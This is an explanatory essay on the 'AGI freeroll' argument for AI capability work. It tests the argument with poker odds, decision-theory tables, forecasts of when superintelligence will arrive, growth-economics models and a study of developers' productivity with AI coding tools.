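# The "AGI freeroll" argument: is AI capability work worthwhile whenever superintelligence arrives?

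## What a freeroll is and what the argument says

The "AGI freeroll" argument is a case for working to make artificial intelligence (AI) more capable. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and a freeroll is a gambling term for a bet that one can win but cannot lose. According to the argument, if machines far more capable than people are still a long way off, better AI is a useful technology in the meantime, and if they are close, the reward for building them is enormous. On this view, the work is worthwhile in either case, so nobody has to settle the date before starting. The label is informal and has no known published source, though several writers hold parts of the argument.

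### The poker term

Poker players use "freeroll" in two senses. One is a tournament with no entry fee, where entrants risk only their time. Casinos and poker sites mostly run these to attract customers. PokerZone's *Poker Dictionary* gives the example of a $500 tournament for people who have just signed up to a site.

The argument borrows the other sense, a hand that a player can win or split but not lose. Card Player's *Explain Poker Like I'm Five* gives an example from Texas hold'em with two players, here called Ana and Ben. In this game, each player makes the best five-card hand from two private cards and five shared ones. Ana holds the queen and jack of hearts. The first four shared cards are the king and ten of spades and the three and nine of hearts, so she has a straight from nine to king, the best possible hand at that point. Both players bet all their money. Ben then shows the queen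 of diamonds and the jack of clubs, which give him the same straight.

One shared card is still to come. If it is a heart, Ana has five hearts, a flush, which beats a straight, and she wins the whole pot. Any other card leaves them tied, and each takes back half. Eight cards are face up, so 44 remain, and 9 of those are hearts. Ana therefore wins about 20% of the time and ties the rest. If each of them has put in $100, her average profit is 9/44 of Ben's $100, or about $20.

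No card can win Ben the pot, so he can only tie or lose. Poker players call his position a negative freeroll. He loses $20 on average, which is what Ana gains.

Whether a bet is a freeroll also affects how much to stake. According to the Poker Wiki, a player who is freerolling should get as much money into the pot as possible, since at worst the player gets it back. Every further $100 that Ben matches is worth another $20 to Ana. An ordinary good bet can lose, so a sensible gambler limits the stake. Capability work would therefore justify putting in everything if it really is a freeroll, but only a limited stake if it is merely a good bet.

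Ana knows she cannot lose because she can see eight cards and can list the other forty-four. She could not have known this before Ben showed his cards. He might have held two more kings, and then a last card that paired any of the shared ones would have given him a full house and the pot.

### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

AGI is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. Silver, in *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*, reports a similar common usage, in which AGI matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Not everybody finds the term useful. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes experts who disagree about whether AGI is decades away or already here, and mentions reports that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue. AI could meet a revenue definition many years before or after it meets one based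 on tasks.

AI systems don't become AGI on a single day, partly because their abilities are uneven. A system can be far better than people at one task and hopeless at the next. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends watching for specific dangerous abilities instead (cyberattacks, expert virology, autonomous AI research), because a system that cannot fold clothes might not count as AGI but could still threaten national security.

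Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans, or organisations of humans, at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares the AI with humans, while *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, compares it with large organisations. The second standard is higher, because a system that outperforms any one chemist may still be less capable than a chemical company.

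Capability work is research and engineering that makes AI systems able to do more, such as bigger training runs, better algorithms, and better ways for a model to use tools. It differs from safety work, though one project can do both. A timeline is a probability distribution over when AGI or superintelligence arrives. Someone with a "2035 timeline" usually means they see a 50% chance of arrival before 2035, and the remaining probability may extend far beyond that year.

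### The argument

An engineer might have two job offers, one from a company that trains the largest AI models and one from a company that makes database software. She has read forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive and can't tell which to believe. According to the freeroll argument, she can choose the AI job without knowing which is right. If superintelligence is fifty years off or never comes, her work will go into better translation, programming tools and drug discovery, and she will have spent her career on a useful technology, as plenty of engineers do. If it is five years off, she will have helped build the most valuable thing anyone has ever built. In decision theory, the AI job dominates the database job if it does at least as well in every case and better in some.

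Some researchers clearly accept the half of the argument that deals with superintelligence arriving late. In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders published one of the most sceptical forecasts of AGI, yet in the same essay they anticipated "stunning advancements in AI" over the following twenty years. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sanders, who lists his job there as member of the technical staff at OpenAI, agreed that AI would probably bring "immense economic value" well before it transformed the world. Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They expect today's systems to become so cheap to run that their abilities become a commodity, even if the most advanced systems stop improving. None of these researchers calls capability work a free bet.

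If superintelligence arrives early, the size of the benefit depends on what it could do, which is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues take the prospect seriously enough to map four routes to it, but they warn that nobody can be certain such a system would cure ageing or repair the climate. The argument needs the early case to turn out well, but the benefit doesn't have to be "enormous".

To be a freeroll, the work must leave people at least as well off as they would have been without it in *every* outcome, just as Ana does no worse on any of the 44 cards. The ordinary statement of the argument leaves this condition out. Both of its halves describe gains, but there may still be losses, because "superintelligence comes soon" covers the outcomes where it goes wrong as well as those where it goes right. The freeroll claim is therefore much stronger than the claim that the work is worthwhile on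 every timeline, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Why the date is in doubt

The argument would be less attractive if people agreed on the date. They don't, and the spread is very wide.

On the fast side, a forecast quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, defining it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. This definition concerns what the AI could do, so AI could meet it years before doing any of those jobs. For example, one commenter under the post, whose job is near the public sector, describes an employer that blocks all the usual chatbots and supplies a limited government one.

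At the slow end, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4% in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Sanders adds that they put 41% on arrival by 2100, which leaves 59% for later or never, and his quick guess for 2053 is 3%. Their definition requires AI that can learn nearly any human task, including physical ones, and do it at a price that competes with human labour. This is much harder to build than AI that can do office work, and Sanders says that plain AGI by 2043 is far more likely than the transformative kind. So the two forecasts contradict each other less than they appear to, though I doubt that definitions explain the whole gap.

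The 0.4% is the product of many factors. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list the events that all have to happen and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. They give a 60% chance that somebody finds the algorithms in time, 40% that the systems can then learn quickly enough, and 16% that running them becomes cheap enough. Those three alone multiply to just under 4%. The remaining factors, including the risk that war, regulation or a pandemic derails the effort, reduce that by about nine tenths.

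In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a commenter objected at length to this way of reasoning. The commenter called the estimate unnecessarily conjunctive because it treats the steps as separate hurdles, when a big success at one can make up for a shortfall at another. For instance, very efficient algorithms would make cheap chips much less necessary. A co-author replied that the probabilities were conditional, so progress on AGI already raised the later ones. That answers a charge of simple double-counting, but I don't think it fully answers the objection, because a list of required steps still gives little weight to a route that skips one.

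The arithmetic depends on a disputed assumption about how much parallel copies speed up learning. The commenter thought that running ten thousand copies of a system would cut its learning time by a factor of ten or more. The reply was that this works for Go, where a computer can simulate both the board and the score, but works badly for driving, where companies have to put real cars on real roads to learn the results. It is also unclear how thousands of parallel copies would learn to teach children to swim.

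Three years later, part of the forecast looks dated. Genewein and colleagues cite recent achievements that include constructing a proof about the equations of fluid flow and converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. These achievements make the 60% estimate for algorithms seem low, but they have little bearing on the swimming instructor example.

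More recent methods extrapolate from measured trends, but they also have a weakness. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its timelines model on "time horizons". An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kwa notes in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that the model's results are highly sensitive to how much growth in the time horizon speeds up, and that there is little data on this.

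A made-up example shows how much depends on whether the doublings speed up. Suppose the horizon first doubles in four months. If every later doubling takes four months, the horizon keeps growing but always stays finite. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, and if each takes 5% less time, it does so after 80 months. That difference of five percentage points moves the end point by more than three years, yet it could easily be lost in a few years of noisy measurements. Kwa is also unsure what a very long horizon would mean, since the test tasks are self-contained and most human projects that last months involve other people.

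Genewein and colleagues start from computing power, which is easier to measure than ability. Each year, hardware performance per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency 3 times. Multiplied together, these give roughly 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". It is harder to estimate how much this improves abilities. If abilities rise in proportion to compute, they grow exponentially, but if each new step needs ten times the compute of the last, the same increase produces only one step a year. Genewein and colleagues accept that AGI may come within a decade or less, and also that the present approach may reach its limits before 2030. This uncertainty makes an argument that works for any date appealing.

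### A freeroll for whom?

Ana's freeroll was a negative freeroll for Ben, so the term means little unless we specify whose gains and losses it describes. "Capability work is a freeroll" can be a claim about the researcher, the company or humanity, and people can easily hear one of these claims and agree with a different one.

For the researcher, the claim is about a career. Researchers earn a salary whenever superintelligence arrives, can use their skills in other jobs, and might own company shares that become very valuable. But they give up years they could have spent on something else, and they are exposed to the same risk as everyone else if the technology does serious harm. Still, the poker term comes closest to fitting in the researcher's case, at least for money.

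The company is risking its own money, because it pays for data centres and training runs before it knows what customers will pay for the result. Investment in computing hardware has been growing by a factor of about two and a half each year. If the revenue comes too late, the company's investors lose their money, however useful the technology turns out to be to the public. Many railway investors in nineteenth-century Britain similarly lost heavily on lines that went on carrying passengers.

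The third claim, that the work is a freeroll for humanity, is the most ambitious. Humanity has no Ben to win from, so whatever it gains has to be new wealth or knowledge, and any losses fall on people who mostly never chose to take the gamble. How the gains and losses are divided among those people is a separate question. The engineer with two job offers can decide on the first claim alone if she cares only about her own prospects, but she needs the third to judge whether the work is worth doing.

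## The argument as a decision table

### Four premises

The usual statement of the freeroll argument mentions only two cases, early and late. To reach its conclusion, the argument needs four premises:

1. Capability work pays if superintelligence comes late or never.
2. Capability work pays if superintelligence comes early.
3. There are no other cases.
4. Capability work does not make a worse case more likely.

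If all four hold, the engineer with two job offers should take the AI job without asking about the date.

Premise 3 is easy to accept, because once she picks a dividing date, say 2040, superintelligence either arrives before it or doesn't. "Pays" has to mean that the work does better than whatever she would do instead. If the AI job does some good in both cases but the database job would do more, the AI job is the wrong choice. Work can also "pay" in a case that ends badly, if things would have ended worse without it.

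Decision theorists lay out such choices in a table, with a row for each act, a column for each state of the world and an outcome in each cell. In the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, the states are features of the world that the person is unsure about and cannot control. The engineer's table looks like this:

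| | Superintelligence comes early | It comes late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Take the AI job | She helped to build it | She helped to build a useful technology |
| Take the database job | Others built it without her | AI is slightly less useful than it would have been |

### Dominance and the sure-thing principle

To compare the rows, decision theorists give each outcome a utility, a number that measures how much somebody values it. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* states the Dominance Principle: if one act has a better outcome than another in every possible state, prefer that act. A slightly weaker version that allows ties, like those in Ana's poker hand, is enough for the freeroll argument.

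Dominance arguments are attractive because they don't require probabilities. If the top row is better in both columns, the probability of each column doesn't seem to matter.

Savage illustrated a closely related idea in 1954 with a story about a businessman who is considering buying a property. Its value to him depends on the next presidential election. He decides that he would buy it if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and that he would also buy it if he knew the Republican was going to win. So he decides to buy, although he doesn't know who will win. Savage called the rule behind this decision the sure-thing principle. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, reports Savage's remark that no other principle of its kind is so readily accepted.

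The engineer reasons exactly as the businessman does, with dates in place of parties.

Savage also gave a formal version of the principle, in which states where two acts have the same outcome should play no part in the choice between them. For example, if a comet will destroy the Earth next year whatever the engineer does, the comet gives her no reason to prefer one job to the other.

### When the choice changes the odds

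Dominance reasoning sometimes leads to bad decisions. Titelbaum borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Weirich, in which a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. The student values passing at 20 if he doesn't study and 18 if he does, because studying takes effort. He values failing at −3 if he doesn't study and −5 if he does. Not studying is 2 better whether he passes or fails, so by dominance reasoning he shouldn't study, even though studying would make him more likely to pass.

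His mistake is obvious, because studying makes him more likely to pass. Passing is worth 23 more than failing, so studying is the better choice if it raises his chance of passing by more than 2/23, or about 9 percentage points.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used a grimmer example in his book *The Logic of Decision*. A nation must choose whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will copy the choice. War is worse if both sides have the weapons. Peace is also worse with them, because of the danger of accidents. Titelbaum gives the example these numbers:

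| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is 50 better in both columns, and Savage's principle seems to settle the matter. But a believer in deterrence thinks that the weapons themselves prevent war. Suppose she puts the chance of war at 10% if the nation arms and 80% if it disarms. To find the expected value of each act, she multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results:

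- Arm: 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10
- Disarm: 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30

By her own figures she should arm, even though disarming is better in war and better in peace.

If she thought that disarming would leave the chance of war below 60%, then by the same calculation she should disarm. So the example doesn't show that deterrence works, only that she has to do the calculation. The blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) quotes Jeffrey's diagnosis, which is that dominance reasoning is correct with the extra premise that the probabilities of the conditions "are the same, no matter which act is performed". This premise is called act-state independence.

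Jeffrey also noticed a way for supporters of disarmament to save their argument. They could argue that the weapons make deliberate war less likely but accidental war more likely by the same amount. The chance of war would then be the same in both rows, and dominance reasoning would work again. A defender of the freeroll argument could similarly argue that capability work raises some dangers and lowers others equally, but would need evidence that the effects balance.

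Premise 4 is weaker than Jeffrey's extra premise. He required the probabilities to stay the same, while the freeroll argument allows them to change as long as they move towards the better case. If going to the pub somehow made a student more likely to pass, he would have an even stronger reason to go.

### A worked table for capability work

Suppose that a large group of researchers has to decide whether to work on AI capabilities, and that these numbers measure how well things turn out for humanity:

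| | Superintelligence comes early | It comes late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Work | −18 | 42 |
| Refrain | −20 | 40 |

The numbers are illustrative. They reflect the assumptions that early arrival is bad on average, perhaps because people have had less time to prepare, and that the work slightly improves the outcome in either case. Working scores 2 higher than refraining in both columns, so it dominates.

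If the chance of early arrival is 40% whatever the researchers do, working has an expected value of 18 and refraining has 16. Dominance gives the right answer here. Now suppose that the work brings the date forward and raises the chance of early arrival from 40% to 50%:

- Work: 0.5 × (−18) + 0.5 × 42 = 12
- Refrain: 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 40 = 16

Refraining is now better by 4, although no number in the table has changed.

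A much smaller shift would have been enough. Late arrival is worth 60 more than early arrival to those who work, so each percentage point that moves from late to early lowers their expected value by 0.6. A rise of 3.3 points in the probability of early arrival, from 40% to 43.3%, therefore cancels their advantage of 2. In general, the rise needed to cancel the advantage is the advantage within each column divided by the gap between the columns. In the nuclear example it is 50 points, because disarming is much better within each column. The freeroll argument is more fragile when the arrival date matters a lot and the work improves each case only a little.

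A single engineer cannot move the date by ten points, or by any measurable amount, but she can't add 2 to each column either. If she does a millionth of the group's work and both effects shrink in proportion, she still makes things worse, but only very slightly.

Someone who expects early superintelligence to be wonderful would put higher values in the first column. If it read 102 and 100, working would score 72 against 64, and bringing the date forward would be another reason to do it. So the table shows that the engineer has to consider whether her work changes the date and whether an earlier date is better, two questions the freeroll argument was supposed to let her ignore. It doesn't prove that capability work is a mistake.

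### Trying to restore independence

Savage knew that his principle needed states that don't depend on acts, and his followers have a standard way to repair tables that don't meet this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a smoker deciding whether to quit. Labeling the columns by how long he will live doesn't meet the requirement, because smoking affects that. Savage would relabel them by how his body tends to react to smoking, which is the same whether he quits or not.

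The same repair works for the capability table. Instead of asking when superintelligence arrives, the columns can describe how its arrival depends on the work:

| | Early either way (40%) | Early only if they work (10%) | Late or never either way (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | −18 | −18 | 42 |
| Refrain | −20 | 40 | 40 |

These probabilities are the same in both rows, so Savage's requirement holds, and the expected values are still 12 and 16. But working no longer dominates, because in the middle column it leads to −18 while refraining leads to 40. The first table didn't show this damage because working does it by moving the outcome from one column to the other. Keeping dominance requires showing that the middle column is empty, which is premise 4 again for a table where early arrival is the worse case.

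### Causes and symptoms

Philosophers disagree about what it means for an act to change the odds. Evidential decision theory, which grew out of Jeffrey's work, uses the probability of a state given that the person performs the act. Causal decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, replaces this with a causal probability, which counts only what the act brings about.

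Evidential and causal calculations can disagree when an act is a sign of an outcome but doesn't cause it. In *Decision*, Jeffrey discusses the statistician R. A. Fisher's hypothesis from the 1950s that a gene inclines people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In Jeffrey's made-up figures, the chance of cancer is 9.3% for people who go on smoking and 2.5% for people who quit. If Fisher had been right, quitting would have been a sign of good genes but would not have improved anyone's health. A simple evidential calculation still counts the lower figure in favour of quitting, while a causal one doesn't.

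The two theories agree about the capability table because the work itself adds the ten points, through better algorithms and larger training runs. Both therefore use 50% for working and 40% for refraining, and both recommend refraining. They could differ if taking an AI job were only a sign that superintelligence was near, for example because engineers crowd into a field that is about to succeed. Pearl's corrected version of the sure-thing principle makes the same distinction. It allows acts and states to be correlated, and excludes only acts that change the probabilities of the states.

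### What an average can hide

Each number in the table is an average over many possible futures, and averages can mislead even when the arithmetic is right. Pearl mentions a joke, often credited to the comedian Will Rogers, that people who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. Both averages can rise without anyone becoming more intelligent if the people who move are below the average in the state they leave and above it in the state they join.

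Capability work could improve both columns in the same way, without making any future better. Suppose there are five equally likely futures if the researchers refrain. Two are early, worth −30 and −10, and three are late, worth 20, 40 and 60. The averages are −20 and 40, as in the bottom row of the table. Now suppose the work moves the future worth 20 into the early group and reduces its value to 10 because people have less time to prepare. The early average rises from −20 to −10, and the late average rises from 40 to 50. Working now looks better by 10 in both columns, even though it makes one future worse and leaves the value of the other four unchanged.

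More seriously, the early column mixes good arrivals with bad ones, which Savage's theory doesn't permit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, outcomes in the theory must be specific in every way that matters to their value. If someone likes lemonade better on hot days, "I drink lemonade" is too vague an outcome because it leaves out the weather. Whether humanity survives presumably matters to the value of an early arrival, so the table has to include that too.

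Suppose, then, that one early arrival in five goes badly. The averages of −18 and −20 might come from these numbers:

| | Early, goes well | Early, goes badly | Late or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 110 | −530 | 42 |
| Refrain | 100 | −500 | 40 |

The work makes the good future better, but it also makes the bad one worse, because a more capable system can do more damage. Working therefore no longer dominates, even if it has no effect on when superintelligence arrives. It still has the higher expected value, 18 against 16, but that is the usual argument for taking a risky bet, and it requires the researchers to know how likely the bad future is.

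They also need to know whether their work changes that likelihood. If the work doesn't change the arrival date but raises the share of early arrivals that go badly from 20% to 21%, its expected value falls to about 15.4, below that of refraining. Nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe to anywhere near one percentage point.

A defender might answer that the two rows should be equal in the bad column, because if superintelligence is going to kill everyone, a little extra capability can't make that worse. This answer has some force, since by Savage's formal principle the researchers should then ignore that column, and working would still be at least as good in every column. But the answer holds only if the catastrophe is total and the work doesn't make it more likely. In a partial catastrophe, such as a huge cyberattack, more capability can easily mean more harm.

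Another answer is that the prize in the good column is so large that the rest hardly matters. This is also an expected-value argument, and it fails if the prize is treated as infinite. *Commonplaces and Comments 5* describes the problem in Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it wise to try to believe in God. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that with an infinite reward, every strategy with some chance of success is equally good. Having a beer, with a 0.01% chance of leading to faith, has the same infinite expected value as living among worshippers, with a 99% chance. If the prize for superintelligence were infinite, the database job would be as good as the AI job, provided that work on databases had any chance of helping to bring superintelligence about.

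### Bets, options and robust plans

People who call capability work a freeroll may mean only that it is a favourable bet, which can lose but wins on average. Titelbaum describes a Massachusetts lottery whose rules sometimes made tickets worth more than they cost. On one day in 2005, a $2 ticket had an expected value of $5.53. In August 2010, a group led by a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology bought about 700,000 tickets in a day, spending $1.4 million and collecting about $2.1 million. Most people who bought a single ticket would still have lost their $2. The group made the bet fairly safe by buying so many tickets, but humanity cannot spread its risk across many arrivals of superintelligence.

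Proponents of the argument might also use "freeroll" to mean a cheap option. For example, a film company could pay a novelist $10,000 for the right to film her book within two years. If it decides against the film, it loses only the $10,000. An option is not quite a freeroll, because the buyer pays for it, but the possible loss is small and known in advance. Capability work resembles an option only if people can later choose not to use its results.

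Or they might mean that the work is robust, meaning that it turns out acceptably whatever the date. Titelbaum's umbrella example shows how this differs from dominance. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a value of −1, having none in the rain has a value of −10, and the other two outcomes have a value of 0. With a 30% chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected value of −0.7 and leaving it has −3. Taking it is sensible and never turns out badly, but it isn't a freeroll, because on most days leaving it at home would have been better.

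Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues for a different kind of robustness. He wants people to hedge against transformative AI arriving early without committing everything to that possibility. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he put his median date for it at 2038, but he is too uncertain to rule out its arrival within nine months.

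The engineer with two job offers starts from the same uncertainty and looks for one kind of work that wins whatever the date. Ord recommends a portfolio, in which different people specialise in different dates and many projects will turn out to have been aimed at the wrong date. He says that if transformative AI is two years away, there is no point in trying to build a European alternative to the American companies, but if it is ten years away, that could be the most important project of all. He thinks such a project may deserve a place in the portfolio even though it loses in one column of the table.

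Ord accepts these losses because a long project can still be worth more than a quick one. A five-year project might lose as much as half of its expected value because AI could arrive before it is finished. If it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick project, it would still do five times as much good in expectation. He warns that people tend to imagine how foolish they would feel if AI overtook their work, and that feeling foolish wouldn't show that they had chosen badly.

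His portfolio also differs from the freeroll argument because it is mostly preparation, such as treaties, institutions and AI safety research. He also supports a moratorium on superintelligence. He rejects the idea that not knowing the date lets people pick whichever timeline suits them. In his view, uncertainty about the date is a reason to prepare for several dates, but not a reason to make superintelligence arrive sooner.

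## Whether advanced AI transforms the world, and what it pays if it does not

If superintelligence comes early, its value will depend on how capable it is and on how much faster people can build houses, cure diseases or run companies with it. Economists disagree about how much faster that would be. They have also begun to measure what today's AI is worth, which matters if superintelligence comes late or never.

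### How output could feed its own growth

The American economy has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). At that rate output doubles every 35 years. One limit on growth is that companies can buy more machines but cannot produce more workers. A workshop with ten tailors and ten sewing machines gains little from ten more machines.

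Economists often describe this with the formula Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. Doubling capital alone raises output by about 26%, while doubling both capital and labour doubles output.

AI that could do every job would turn labour into something companies can buy. Suppose an artificial worker costs $100,000, including its share of a data centre, and earns $50,000 a year after electricity and repairs. If the owners reinvest all the earnings in more artificial workers, their number grows by 50% a year, and a thousand become about 58,000 in ten years. If the owners reinvest only a fifth, the number grows by 10% a year, still five times the average American growth rate.

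Growth in this example is fast but steady, because each doubling takes as long as the one before. It would speed up if some of the artificial workers did research. Their discoveries would raise A, so each worker would earn more than $50,000, and the owners could afford the next thousand workers sooner. The larger economy could then support more research. Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth.

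All of this assumes AI can do *every* job. If a few jobs still need people, the owners soon have plenty of artificial workers but not enough human ones.

### The slow half of the job

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, five to discover and five to test on patients. If AI could discover drugs instantly, a new one would still take five years, so faster discovery can at most double the speed of the whole process. If AI only makes discovery ten times faster, the drug takes five and a half years, and the process is about 1.8 times as fast. In general, removing a share *s* of the time makes a process 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Removing 90% of the time makes it 10 times as fast, and removing 99% makes it 100 times as fast.

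Growth economists call the remaining slow steps "weak links". Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than computers had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

He also calculates that infinite free software would make Americans only about 2% richer if weak links strongly limit output. In that case, an infinite supply of one thing makes a country richer only by about that thing's share of the economy, and software makes up about 2% of American output.

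Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model of this kind and fitted it to American history. They found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. So a company that hands a task to machines saves money at once and saves more each year as the machines improve. About half of past growth came from automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February.

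Even so, Jones and Tonetti expect AI to add little for some time, because people will go on doing many of the tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their estimates that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100. Over fourteen years, 4% is about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary.

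They also consider much faster scenarios. In the fastest, which applies Moore's law (the rapid, regular improvement of computer chips) to everything, economic growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) reports this figure but argues that it is too low. It predicts at least 30% by then, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Either rate would be a transformation, since the economy would double in under six years at 13% and in about two years and eight months at 30%.

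The formula for the drug helps explain why current evidence does little to settle the disagreement. Automating the first 90% of the work makes a process ten times faster, and automating the next 9% makes it ten times faster again, so most of the speedup comes at the end. Two economists could agree about everything AI has done so far and still disagree about whether the last few tasks will take five years to automate or fifty. Jones accepts that growth could take off once machines have replaced the vast majority of weak links, so his argument is mainly about when that will happen.

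### From invention to use

A machine may be able to do a job for years before anyone lets it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, emphasise this delay in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and the slow process of people and organisations learning to use those products. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, at a speed that depends more on institutions than on laboratories. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

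Electricity is an example of the delay. Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, left everything else as it was, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that adoption is hard but expects it to go faster. In *My AI Opinions*, he defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than ten. He starts from the personal computer, which took about twenty years to spread after it became invaluable for most jobs, and halves that figure because AI has spread faster so far.

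He thinks the gap could be even shorter because AI could organise its own adoption. A company that bought computers in the 1980s needed technicians, special software and staff training, whereas a company that bought AGI could have the AI do all of that, starting the next day. But he also considers regulation a very strong reason to expect delay, although it has set back even Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years.

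Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the idea that cleverer AI can simply manage its own introduction, because the delay comes from people needing to trust it, change their habits and rewrite their rules. A hospital does not start using a new system just because the system has written a good plan for its own installation. But Alexander is surely right that AI can do some of the work, such as connecting old databases and writing training manuals. Nobody has measured how much of the ten or twenty years consists of that kind of work.

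Alexander also gives even odds that AI will surpass the greatest human geniuses in most fields within four years of AGI. Since his middle estimate for the diffusion gap is ten years, he expects superhuman AI to exist before ordinary offices have finished adopting human-level AI. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, half of all jobs are automated by the late 2030s, and explosive growth occurs around the same time. Someone who bets on this scenario could be right about the date of AGI and still wait most of a decade for the return.

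### Large gains and large losses

Superintelligence could remake the economy within a few years only if it could do nearly everything without human help. It could then also do the work of a hacker, a weapons designer or a propagandist on its own. Anyone who assumes this level of ability when estimating the gains from AI has to assume it when estimating the losses as well.

In the world that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, people adopt AI slowly and keep control of it. The harms are more manageable than in a world that AI transforms quickly, but the gains are smaller and come later. Either picture could be right. The freeroll argument becomes much too easy to make when someone combines the gains of the fast world with the harms of the slow one.

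To see how much this mistake matters, suppose that transformative AI brings a gain of 1,000 if it goes well and a loss of 1,000 if it goes badly, while ordinary AI brings a gain or loss of 10. Either kind is worth having if the chance that it goes well is above 50%. But if we combine the gain from transformative AI with the loss from ordinary AI, the bet looks favourable whenever the chance of success is above about 1%. The real gains and losses need not be equal, but each pair has to come from the same kind of AI.

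Jones adds that the bottlenecks which slow the benefits may speed up the risks. Some of the dangers could therefore arrive well before most of the gains. A restaurant needs fresh ingredients, a good cook, clean plates and somebody to serve the food, so a better cook improves it only a little, but one contaminated ingredient can close it. Similarly, AI that is superhuman only at programming could not make the economy several times larger, because programming is a small part of the economy. But Jones warns that a criminal could use such an AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

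Attackers face bottlenecks too. Someone who designs a biological virus on a computer still has to grow and spread it, and may fail at either. The risks therefore outpace the benefits most in attacks that consist almost entirely of software. Defenders would narrow that gap if they could use the same software to find and repair weaknesses.

### What programmers have gained so far

If superintelligence comes late or never, the argument depends on capability work having been worthwhile as ordinary technology. The best evidence comes from programming, where people adopted AI early and computers record almost every step of the work.

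*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked his engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for colleagues to check before it becomes part of the product. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

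The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. Some of this increase may have had nothing to do with AI, for example if the whole company became busier. He and colleagues therefore measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared this with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their preferred estimate is that adopting AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

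Most of the gain came gradually. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began to use AI and kept growing as the developer used it more. But AI use was not randomly assigned, and developers who were becoming more productive anyway may also have used it more. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

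The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers apparently didn't split their work into several small pull requests, which would have been the easiest way to cheat on the public target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled the gap. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, though some defects take years to appear.

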